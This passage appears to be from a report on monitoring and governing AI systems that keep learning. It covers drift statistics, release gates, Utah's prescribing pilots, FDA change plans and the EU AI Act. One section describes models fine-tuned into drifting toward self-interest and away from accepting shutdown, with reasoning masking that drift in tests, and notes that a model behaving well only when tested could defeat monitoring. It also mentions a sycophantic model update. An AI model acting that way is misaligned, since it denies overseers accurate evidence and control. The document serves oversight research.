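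A simple statistic for outputs is $D$, the share of requests on which two versions produce different types of outcome. *RADE* points out that $D$ misses changes in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, the benefits assistant could refer the same claims as before while its letters to claimants got worse. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring the answers for correctness, and testing each update on both a persistent set of cases and a fresh one.

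Output monitoring is most useful to organisations that rent a model and can't see when it changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method that requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens. The researchers queried 189 language-model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's and counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Two of the providers, when asked about the changes, said they could not share details. The method can reveal an undisclosed change within about a day, but not whether the new version is better or worse.

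### Accuracy on old and new cases

A fixed reference set allows a precise comparison of two versions because both are tested on the same cases. Suppose the current version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the new version gets 30 of those wrong but corrects 10 of the current version's errors. The new version's accuracy is two percentage points lower, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Testing each version on a different 1,000 cases would have raised the standard error to about 1.4 points, and the same drop could easily have been due to chance.

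But a fixed set can't reveal a change in the world, and it wears out as developers reuse it. Fresh cases avoid both problems, but they don't show whether the world or the system caused a fall in accuracy. An office that has kept its release version can find out by running both versions on both sets, as in this hypothetical example:

| | Fixed set from release | Cases verified this month |
|---|---|---|
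| Release version | 92% | 86% |
| Current version | 88% | 82% |

Both versions do six points worse on the new cases, which suggests that the claims have become harder or the rules have changed. The current version does four points worse than the release version on both sets, so its learning since release has also made it worse. Real results are rarely this clear, and with only a few hundred new cases, differences of this size could be noise.

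### Why unlabelled data is not enough

Fresh labels are expensive and arrive late, so several methods try to estimate accuracy without them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the model's confidence. Suppose a model gets 10% of its labelled test cases wrong. The method finds the threshold, say 0.7, that the model's confidence falls below on 10% of all the test cases. If confidence is below 0.7 on 18% of this month's cases, the estimated error is 18%. On standard image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

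Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of change. When flu becomes rarer among patients with the same symptoms, the flu model's accuracy falls, but the symptoms and the model's confidence stay the same. An accuracy estimate based only on the symptoms and confidence must also stay the same, so it will be wrong either before or after the change.

In general, the programme has the old distribution of inputs and correct answers, $p_{\text{old}}(x,y)$, and the new distribution of inputs, $p_{\text{new}}(x)$. Accuracy also depends on how correct answers now relate to inputs, $p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$. Their theorem states that the accuracy of an arbitrary model can be determined only if a further assumption, combined with these distributions, leaves just one possible $p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$.

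Researchers commonly assume one of two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each answer for a given input doesn't. In label shift, the mix of answers changes but the inputs typical of each answer don't. A hypothetical clinic shows how much the choice can matter. Half its patients have flu. Of those with flu, 90% have a fever, compared with 30% of the others. The clinic's model predicts flu for everyone with a fever and is right 80% of the time. The next month, the share of patients with a fever rises from 60% to 75%.

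If the reason is that people without a fever have started staying at home, this is covariate shift. A patient with a fever still has a 75% chance of flu, and one without has a 12.5% chance, so the model's accuracy is

$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.875 \approx 78\%.$$

If the reason is an outbreak, this is label shift. The share of patients with flu must have risen to 75% to produce that many fevers, and the accuracy is

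$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.7 = 85\%.$$

The same unlabelled data are therefore consistent with both a small loss of accuracy and a clear gain. To tell which has happened, somebody has to know why more patients have fevers, or test some of them. Both assumptions can also be wrong at once. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that an epidemic changes how many people are ill, while mutations and vaccines change the symptoms.

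### Correcting an automatic judge

A small number of verified cases can make a large amount of unverified data useful. Suppose the benefits office has an automatic judge, such as another language model, that passes or fails each of the assistant's outputs. It passes 92% of 10,000 outputs. Senior caseworkers then check 200 other outputs chosen at random. The judge passed 184 of these, but the caseworkers found only 172 acceptable. The judge had passed 14 bad outputs and failed two good ones.

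If the office trusts the judge, it reports 92%, give or take 0.5 points. That range is narrow because the sample is large, but it doesn't include the judge's errors. If the office uses only the caseworkers' decisions, it gets 86%, give or take 4.8 points.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. They start from the judge's average on the large sample and subtract its average error on the verified one:

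$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big).$$

Here $f$ is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), $\tilde X_1$ to $\tilde X_N$ are the 10,000 unverified outputs, $X_1$ to $X_n$ are the 200 verified ones, and $Y_i$ is the caseworkers' verdict. The judge was too generous by $12/200 = 6$ points, so the estimate is $92 - 6 = 86\%$. Its 95% margin of error is

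$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0764}{200}+\frac{0.0736}{10{,}000}} \approx 3.9 \text{ points}.$$

The margin shrinks from 4.8 to 3.9 points because the judge's errors vary less than the verdicts (0.0764 against 0.1204). To get the same precision from caseworkers alone, the office would have to verify about 310 cases instead of 200. The saving is useful, but 10,000 automatic verdicts replace only about 110 human ones.

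The estimate stays centred on the truth however bad the judge is, but a bad judge can widen the margin of error. If the judge had disagreed with the caseworkers on 40 of the 200 outputs, with the same totals, the margin would have been 6.2 points, compared with 4.8 points without the judge. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the judge's verdicts according to how well they correlate with the verified answers. With 40 disagreements, the verdicts don't correlate with the verified answers at all, so their weight falls to zero and the margin returns to 4.8 points.

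The basic method assumes that both samples come from the same population. If caseworkers verify only simple claims, or last year's claims, the correction will be wrong for the rest. The judge must also be independent of the verified cases, a condition that *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. If developers adjust the judge until it agrees with the caseworkers on those 200 outputs, its error will shrink on those outputs but not on others, and the corrected figure will be too high.

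### Checking every week without false alarms

Monitoring for drift means testing for it repeatedly, which raises the risk of a false alarm. A standard test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is used once. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 14.2% after five looks at accumulating data, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. The measured average fluctuates at random, and each look is another chance to catch it at an extreme. The risk grows more slowly than it would with independent tests because each look includes the earlier data.

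If the number of tests is known in advance, a stricter significance threshold is enough to control the risk of a false positive. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a case in which testing ten times at the 5% level raised that risk to nearly 20%, and testing at 1.07% instead brought it back to 5%. But a deployed system is monitored with no planned last test, so the number of tests isn't known in advance.

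Podkopaev and Ramdas use a sequential test, which, like the leakage certificates for updates, remains valid however often anyone checks it. The programme first chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the increase in error it is willing to ignore. From labelled cases at release, it calculates $U$, an upper limit on the original error rate. After each new labelled case, it updates $L_t$, a lower limit on the average error rate since release. An alarm goes off when

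$$L_t > U + \varepsilon.$$

The lower limit $L_t$ has, say, a 2.5% chance of ever being too high during the system's life, whereas an ordinary lower limit has that chance at each check. If $U$ also has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the lifetime risk of a false alarm is at most 5%. The test requires no assumption about how the data change, and it can use labels that arrive late or in batches.

The drawback is a less sensitive alarm. Suppose a model got 10% of 1,000 cases wrong at release. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the upper limit for a sample of that size was about 2.5 points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm goes off only when the lower limit on the deployed model's error rate passes 17.5%. A system whose error settles at 16% has exceeded the tolerance but will probably never trigger the alarm.

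Averaging since release is also slow to reveal late deterioration. If the error rate is 10% for twelve months and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another four months to reach 15%. Starting a new test every day and acting on the first alarm is one remedy, but it removes the lifetime guarantee. With a 5% limit for each test, the guaranteed average time between false alarms is only 20 days. Raising it to about a year requires a limit of roughly 0.3%.

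*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines sequential testing with the corrected judge. In its test, a small language model answered exam-style questions, with one verified answer and 15 unverified ones at each step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error passed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, or about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Using the verified answers alone, the alarm came at about step 530.

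The gain is modest, and most of the delay remains. About 220 steps, or some 3,500 answers, passed between the breach and the alarm, in experiments that generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. More verified answers per step would probably help more than a better judge. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library with a similar monitor for weekly batches, though the monitor's guarantee is approximate and requires enough human labels in every batch.

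Other monitors, such as the one in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), use no labels. Zhang and colleagues object that these monitors depend on assumptions about the deployed model's confidence that are hard to check. In their test with increasingly noisy images, a label-free monitor never raised an alarm, while the combined method raised one 160 steps after the breach.

The automatic judge can drift too, for example if its provider updates it, and the system then appears to improve or deteriorate when it has not changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests for this by regularly comparing the judge with verified answers. On data without any drift, a common method that repeats an ordinary test over a moving window raised false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A sequential test raised them in no more than 3% of runs. It caught 97% of the changes in the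 judge on the first dataset and between 83% and 100% on the second, where a slight increase in leniency was the hardest to detect.

### Changes in a language model's disposition

Some of the behaviour that matters most, such as whether a language model accepts being shut down, can't be checked against an outcome. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls such stable tendencies a model's disposition. It treats a behavioural test like a laboratory scale, which technicians check by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known mass.

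Here the reference data are questions with an agreed right answer. Thirty concern self-interest and test whether the model declines resources or access its task doesn't require. Another 30 concern oversight and test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six paraphrases. Another 35 are harmful requests from a public test, which the model should refuse. A separate language model classifies each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned replies.

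To measure noise, Kaplan had every version of a model answer every question twice. The model didn't change between runs, so any gap between the two sets of answers is noise. Across 40 versions, the gap on self-interest was typically about three points. Its 95% confidence interval excluded zero for two versions, the number expected by chance. When the classifier rescored 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, so most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. Adding questions would therefore improve the measurement more than using a better classifier.

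To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Of the two models, only Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers. Kaplan compared each model with a version fine-tuned only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points.

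| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the instrument could reliably detect a change of about three points in Qwen's answers on self-interest, but it detected no drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights had already drifted by 30 points when 75% were harmful. A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate run at 75%, the measured drift was 21 points with no reasoning and five points after 256 tokens of reasoning.

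The reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so the model wasn't reaching a bad conclusion in its reasoning and then concealing it. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Whatever the cause, a test with reasoning on is weak evidence of how a service will behave if it shortens or disables reasoning to save money. Kaplan recommends testing both ways.

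Averages over many traits can hide drift as well. In a preliminary run, a score covering seven traits moved by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest alone fell by about 18 points. Many published comparisons are also too small for what they are meant to measure. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

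Kaplan also measured the models' internal activations, which shifted steadily with the share of harmful data even when Qwen's answers with reasoning did not. But fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the power-seeking measurement about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model's answers on self-interest any less aligned. Such measurements are sensitive to change but poor at showing whether the change is harmful.

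The method is less sensitive for Llama, and for Qwen with reasoning off. The smallest change it could detect there was about 6.5 to 11 points overall, and 11 to 23 on harmful requests. Halving those figures would take four times as many questions. The study covers only two small models whose drift Kaplan induced on purpose, and the method has not been tried on updates from a provider. The questions also look like test questions. The models drifted no less on the ones that looked most like tests, but a model that deliberately behaved well in tests could still defeat the method.

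### What a system's own record cannot settle

All of these accuracy and disposition measurements depend on something from outside the system, such as a caseworker's decision or a question with an agreed answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that in some cases this is unavoidable. By drift they mean that the goal a system is actually pursuing has departed from the goal that people authorised. Their argument has two premises:

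- Two runs of the system are possible that leave exactly the same internal record, although one has drifted and the other hasn't. The record includes every input, output, internal state and log that the system can read.
- The monitor has access only to that record.

Given identical records, the monitor must return the same verdict on both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help, however capable they are.

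Their example is a coding agent that should update a particular service but can reach it only through an alias, a name that the network translates into an address. If somebody redirects the alias to a different service that responds identically, the agent changes the wrong service while its logs look correct. An authenticated identity for the service would show which one the agent had reached. The bank's sanctions assistant could face a similar problem, because the file it downloads might not show whether the list has been discontinued.

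The argument has the same structure as Garg and colleagues' proof, in which two different states of the world produce the same unlabelled data. It is sound, but its force depends entirely on the first premise, which Li and colleagues say has to be established for each deployment. When a program must compile or a proof must check, the record can answer the question without an outside reference during the run. People still have to confirm beforehand that the specification matches what they want.

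A second result is that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it will keep its goal forever. Such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer that question for all programs. The result still allows checks that cover a fixed number of steps or that may answer "don't know", but it means that some checking has to happen while the system runs.

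Li and colleagues offer a simple rule for spacing those checks. If each step is correct with probability at least $p$, given that the earlier ones were, then $L$ steps are all correct with probability at least $p^L$. With $p = 0.95$, that lower bound stays above one half for up to 13 steps. Establishing $p$ for a real system is the hard part, and it again requires verified cases.

The argument does not rule out statistical monitoring either. Methods such as prediction-powered inference and sequential tests use reference labels and a sound sampling plan to keep errors to a stated rate, though they do not give certainty about every run. A detector that reads only the record can still help find unusual behaviour if someone has validated it against outside answers.

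Li and colleagues go further and conclude that human judgment is a structural requirement of any AI system that serves human purposes. The proof doesn't establish this, because the missing information could come from a sensor, a database or an authenticated address. Their case for human judgment rests on the separate premise that, while information can show whether a system is still pursuing its authorised goal, only the people or institutions responsible for it may decide what that goal should be.

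## Limits a programme sets on what may change

To decide a system's goal, the people responsible for it need a way to enforce their decision while the system learns. Usually they write down in advance what the system may do, what it may learn from and which tests an update must pass. These programme-level constraints hold only if something outside the model enforces them.

### What the limits bind

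The table shows limits that the benefits office might set for its assistant, and how each could still fail.

| What the limit binds | Example | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The assistant never closes a claim with conflicting documents | Nobody notices that the documents conflict |
| Training data | It learns only from decisions that a caseworker has checked | Caseworkers rarely check unusual claims |
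| Size of updates | No version may change more than 2% of the release version's decisions | A harmful change affects less than 2% |
| Frequency of updates | The office releases one update a month at most | The assistant is a month late in learning a new rule |
| Release | A candidate must pass every test on a list | No test covers the behaviour that changed |
| Rollback | The earlier version returns if caseworkers overturn 8% of a week's decisions | Most errors come to light only on appeal, months later |

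Limits on actions are the strongest because ordinary software can enforce them. When the model proposes to close a claim, a short program can check whether the documents conflict and, if they do, send the claim to a caseworker. Training on user ratings may make the model more likely to close claims, but it can't change the program. This works if the program compares the dates and amounts itself. If it relies on the model to report conflicts, the model can drift into reporting fewer of them, and the limit stops working even though nobody has changed it.

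The limit on size has to refer to a fixed version, because small changes from one version to the next can add up.

How often a system should be updated depends on how soon the office learns whether a decision was correct. If that takes 30 days, a system updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can be, will go through 144 versions before the results for the first are complete.

### One candidate's path to release

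Suppose the office is preparing its November update. It copies the model in service and trains only the copy, so nothing the copy learns can affect a claimant yet. In *SoftModel*, Xie (2026) bases a whole design for lifelong learning on this separation. All training happens in a working copy, which replaces the model in service only if it scores strictly higher on the most recent labelled cases, which the system has not trained on. Xie's models can also add new units, but the units' outgoing weights start at zero, so they don't change any answer until training adjusts those weights.

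The office then runs its reference tests. If a candidate only has to beat the incumbent, some bad updates will pass by luck. Suppose the candidate is really one percentage point worse, because in every 1,000 claims it corrects 20 of the incumbent's errors and makes 30 new ones. On a test of 1,000 claims, it will come out ahead about 7% of the time. An office that tried one such candidate a day, each on fresh claims, would release about two a month. Requiring a lead of at least 14 claims almost eliminates this risk. But a candidate that is really one point better would then fail about 70% of the time, so the office needs a larger test set to block bad updates without delaying good ones.

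If the candidate passes, it goes into a limited trial. The office gives it a random 5% of the month's 8,000 claims, and caseworkers check each decision before it takes effect. The trial can reveal faults that stored test cases miss, such as a broken connection to the payment system, but it is much weaker on rare cases because it includes so few of them. If 2% of claims have conflicting documents, the trial will include about eight. A candidate that referred only 75% of such claims would still refer at least seven of the eight in 37% of trials. The office therefore has to test whether the candidate refers these claims by using its 200 reference claims with conflicting documents.

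A programme can also release an update in stages, for example to 25% of claims and then to all of them, with a pause long enough for complaints to arrive. OpenAI rolled out its sycophantic GPT-4o update too quickly for that.

Finally, the office keeps the old version ready to put back into service by storing the weights together with the system prompt, the search index and the software settings. It should also practise switching back and decide beforehand what will trigger the switch. Otherwise the people who approved an update have to judge under pressure whether it has failed.

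Rolling back a faulty model doesn't undo everything it affected. If the faulty version handled 2,000 claims, its decisions are still in the logs, and the next candidate model may be trained on them. The office has to mark those claims and exclude them from training until someone has checked them. It also has to remove any notes the faulty version saved to memory. If the law has changed since the old version was in service, restoring it may be no safer, so caseworkers may have to take over the affected claims.

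### When the gate lacks the right test

A gate can reject a candidate only for faults that its tests measure. Suppose the office tests candidates on a random sample of claims and on applicants' ratings. A new candidate refers 75% of claims with conflicting documents, down from 95%, but is one percentage point more accurate on all other claims. Since only 2% of claims have conflicting documents, overall accuracy rises by about 0.6 points. Ratings rise too, because applicants dislike referrals. The candidate scores better on both measures, although it is worse at the task the office most wanted to protect. OpenAI's gate failed in much the same way, because no required test measured sycophancy.

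Xie's guarantee has the same limit. The deployed system never adopts a change that scored below the previous version on the evidence available at the time, but the guarantee covers only what the score measures.

The obvious remedy is to test each constraint separately and not average the results. A candidate that fails on conflicting documents is then rejected, however well it does elsewhere. These tests still don't cover behaviour that nobody thought to list. Usama and Qadir count how many decisions have changed outside the area an update was meant to affect. This can reveal that something unexpected has happened but not what it was, so a person can then read a sample of the changed decisions. Testers should also be able to stop a release because they have an impression that something is wrong, as OpenAI has since agreed.

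### Utah's acne pilot

A small programme in Utah puts several of these limits into practice. In October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health began issuing initial prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians oversee it in three stages.

| Stage | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
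| Up to 500 patients | Reviews the AI's prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| Later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI treats only adults, doesn't cover severe acne and can't prescribe oral medicines. It uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance.

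The legal basis is an agreement that adjusts state rules for one product for a limited time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can't grant one unless the agency that regulates the industry takes part. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with its partners lasts 12 months and permits only the services described in the company's proposal. Every party must approve any amendment to the proposal in writing. The company may not sell patients' data and may share it only for listed purposes, such as audits and filling prescriptions. Where applicable, it must also keep its testing systems separate from those that patients use and check its software for tampering. Its terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

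Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but agreement on routine cases is weak evidence about rare, serious errors. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

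The short list of permitted actions limits the harm that an unseen error can do. A patient may get the wrong cream, but not a dangerous tablet. The AI could still make a serious mistake within those limits, such as mistaking another skin condition for acne and delaying the right treatment.

A record of safe prescriptions is also specific to the model version that issued them. If a company replaced its model after the 500th patient, the physicians' reviews would describe the old model. A programme that lets its model learn should therefore send each significant update back to an earlier stage of review.

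An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI run by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, shows how easily a programme can tighten such a list. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar arrangement, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The State of Utah lists several changes to the pilot, including outside validation of the reported data and the removal of one drug. Removing a drug from a list takes effect at once, whereas retraining a model to stop prescribing it takes longer and may not fully work.

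State agreements can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA authorises medical devices, including some software, before companies can sell them. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains its model every month could therefore have to submit a new application each time.

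A predetermined change control plan avoids this by getting approval for future changes along with the device. The FDA proposed the idea for AI in 2019, and Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends three parts:

- A description of modifications states each planned change and the performance the changed device must achieve.
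- A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA recommends a limited number of specific modifications in each plan, so a manufacturer can't just ask for general permission to improve its model. Under the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

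One of the FDA's example scenarios concerns patient-monitoring software. Suppose such software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and that it catches 90% of these events and gives ten false alarms per 100 patient-days. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. The new version must still catch at least 90% of events on records from hospitals that supplied no training data. The figures are invented, but the outcomes in the table follow the FDA's rules.

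| Result of retraining | What follows |
|---|---|
| Catches 92% of events, with seven false alarms | The manufacturer may release it, and must document the change |
| Catches 87% of events, with five false alarms | It fails the pass mark, so the plan does not permit its release |
| Catches 92%, but on records from the training hospitals | The manufacturer broke its protocol and will probably need a new submission |
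| Also predicts instability an hour ahead, which the manufacturer wants to advertise | The plan doesn't cover this use, so it will probably need a new submission |

The second version might be a reasonable trade-off, since staff may respond better to an alarm that is usually right. But the manufacturer can't make that choice after seeing the results. The plan also has to account for treated patients, whose records can make dangerous signs look harmless. If the test records share that fault, a candidate could pass every test in the plan and still be worse.

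A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in legal terms, and the FDA can ask a court to have it seized. A plan is also specific to one version of a device. In its webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), the FDA explained that a manufacturer making a significant change outside the plan must file a new submission and establish the plan again in it.

The law includes a safeguard against gradual drift across products. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the new one must be substantially equivalent to the version the FDA authorised before any changes under that plan. Without this rule, each new device could be compared with a slightly altered predecessor, and small differences could add up without anyone reviewing the total. An altered version can be used for comparison only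 after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

Plans are optional, and their use seems limited so far. A guide from the software vendor IntuitionLabs reports limited adoption among the devices one analyst tracked, but gives no rate for all AI devices.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts a similar idea into general law. It applies to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment.

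Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), likewise defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

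The benefits office's provider could therefore document monthly retraining on checked decisions, with fixed pass marks, and continue it without a new assessment each month. If the assistant began to decide appeals as well, its purpose would change and the exemption wouldn't apply. The main weakness compared with the American system is that a provider could write a generous plan and approve it itself. The FDA examines a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, whereas the AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products carry out their own assessment.

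Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and to address any remaining feedback loops with suitable measures. For the benefits office, this could mean keeping the assistant's unchecked decisions out of its training data and auditing a random share of the claims it closes. The article doesn't prescribe a method or set a numerical limit. Technical standards are supposed to supply this detail, but they are late.

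That delay is one reason the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives for amending the Act. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dates from 8 July 2026. The European Commission's original proposal would have delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The amendment could also weaken the rule on feedback loops in Article 15(4) for some products. It allows the Commission to limit requirements, including those in Articles 9 to 15, where certain EU product laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects, and it cannot lower the overall level of protection. However, product laws written for machines that stay the same after sale may barely cover feedback loops.

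### Whether a plan can cover constant learning

Both systems depend on somebody describing the changes in advance and testing the result before people rely on it. That is practical for a model retrained every month, but harder for one that learns from every conversation, because its provider doesn't know what users will teach it.

Wilf-Townsend makes a broader version of this objection in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025). Many AI rules treat a model as a finished product, so an audit describes its abilities before anyone has used it. If each user's copy then learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users. Responsibility also becomes unclear. In one example, a developer builds a model that doesn't discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may be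 the least able of the three to foresee or detect it.

The FDA's guidance explicitly covers updates that software makes automatically, which it calls continuous learning. A computer can apply fixed pass marks without waiting for a person, but it still needs verified cases. If each gate requires 1,000 new ones and the system updates every five hours, the programme must verify 4,800 cases a day. The benefits office receives fewer than 300 claims a day. Reusing the same cases would reduce the verification work, but the system would gradually adapt to the test.

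A regulator could also approve the method of updating instead of each updated model. This is convincing for small models. ARGO, the flu model, refits its weights every week by a fixed procedure, which a regulator could examine once and understand fairly well. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, where a small change to the weights can affect unrelated behaviour.

The most practical answer is to separate learning from release, as Xie does. The working copy can learn continuously, while the version in service changes only when a candidate passes the gate. Much of the objection still stands, because updates to the service become periodic again. This is a minor drawback for most public services and hospitals. Their verified answers take weeks to arrive, so faster releases would mostly add changes that nobody can yet evaluate. The drawback is greater for a recommender that loses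 accuracy within minutes, though its individual mistakes usually do less harm.

Separate copies for each user remain a problem. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might examine individual copies, which could invade users' privacy, or regulate how developers allow their models to change. A developer could, for example, keep what each person teaches the system in notes that someone can read and delete, and change the weights only in versions that have passed a common gate. The insurance agent's bad lesson could still affect that agent's clients, but it would reach other users' copies only if it passed the gate.

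## How administrators watch the system and step in

A release gate checks an update once, before it goes into service. After that, someone with the authority to act has to notice when the system goes wrong. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many companies offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence includes a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the events that trigger those decisions, and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves.

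The table shows how the benefits office might divide the work.

| Person | Duty | May do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Senior caseworker | Owns the reference claims, and adds, corrects and retires them | Withdraw a faulty reference claim |
| Analyst | Reads the measurements and makes the first diagnosis | Pause learning |
| Service manager (the administrator) | Chooses the response | Restrict the assistant, roll it back or stop it |
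| Developer | Repairs and retrains the model | Change the working copy only |

The developer doesn't control the reference claims, because that would let the developer tune the model to them. The analyst can pause learning at any hour, because yesterday's version stays in service and a mistaken pause does little harm. The pause has to cover stored notes as well as weights. Stopping the assistant sends 8,000 claims a month to caseworkers, so the manager makes that decision.

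The office logs each claim and each system update. For each update, it records the data the system learned from, the test results and who approved it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that when a learning system causes harm, the cause may lie in the original training, in later learning or in both. Without an update log, nobody can tell which of these it was. The office also logs the alarms it dismisses, since several dismissed alarms about the same kind of claim may indicate a real problem.

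### One alarm from start to finish

The office receives about 267 claims a day. The assistant normally notices conflicting documents in around five of them and refers those claims to a caseworker. Suppose that from Thursday to Monday it refers only five such claims in total, when about 25 would be normal. The monitor raises an alarm, and the analyst pauses learning.

A broken data feed, a change in the claims or a change in the model could have caused the drop in referrals. The analyst first runs the release version and the current version on the stored reference claims. Both still refer 190 of the 200 claims with conflicting documents, so the model's learning probably didn't cause the drop. Both versions also refer equally few of the new claims.

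That pattern fits either a change in the world or a broken feed. The analyst has to compare the original documents with what the assistant received to tell which it is. The scanning software stopped passing on second pages on Thursday afternoon, so the conflicts disappeared before the documents reached any model. The program that blocks the closure of conflicting claims reads the same scans, so it failed as well.

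The sudden start was a clue to the cause. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes gradual "soft" failures, which come from shifts in the overall data, from sudden "hard" failures, which a single corrupted or incomplete input can cause. A sudden start doesn't prove that an input was faulty, though, because a new law can also change claims overnight.

| Cause | Useful response | Response that could make things worse |
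|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | Repair it, recheck affected claims and keep them out of training | Retraining, which teaches the model to expect missing pages |
| Changed world | Verify new cases, revise the reference set and retrain | Rolling back to a version that knows even less about the new conditions |
| Changed model | Roll back, then correct the training data or reward | Further training on the same data |

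The manager sends all new claims longer than one page to caseworkers until the scanner works. The office then rechecks the claims the assistant has closed since Thursday, about 20 of which probably had conflicts. The analyst lets learning resume only after this recheck.

### Choosing a response on a limited budget

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, automate part of this choice. Their controller has seven possible actions, priced in arbitrary units:

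| Action | Price |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
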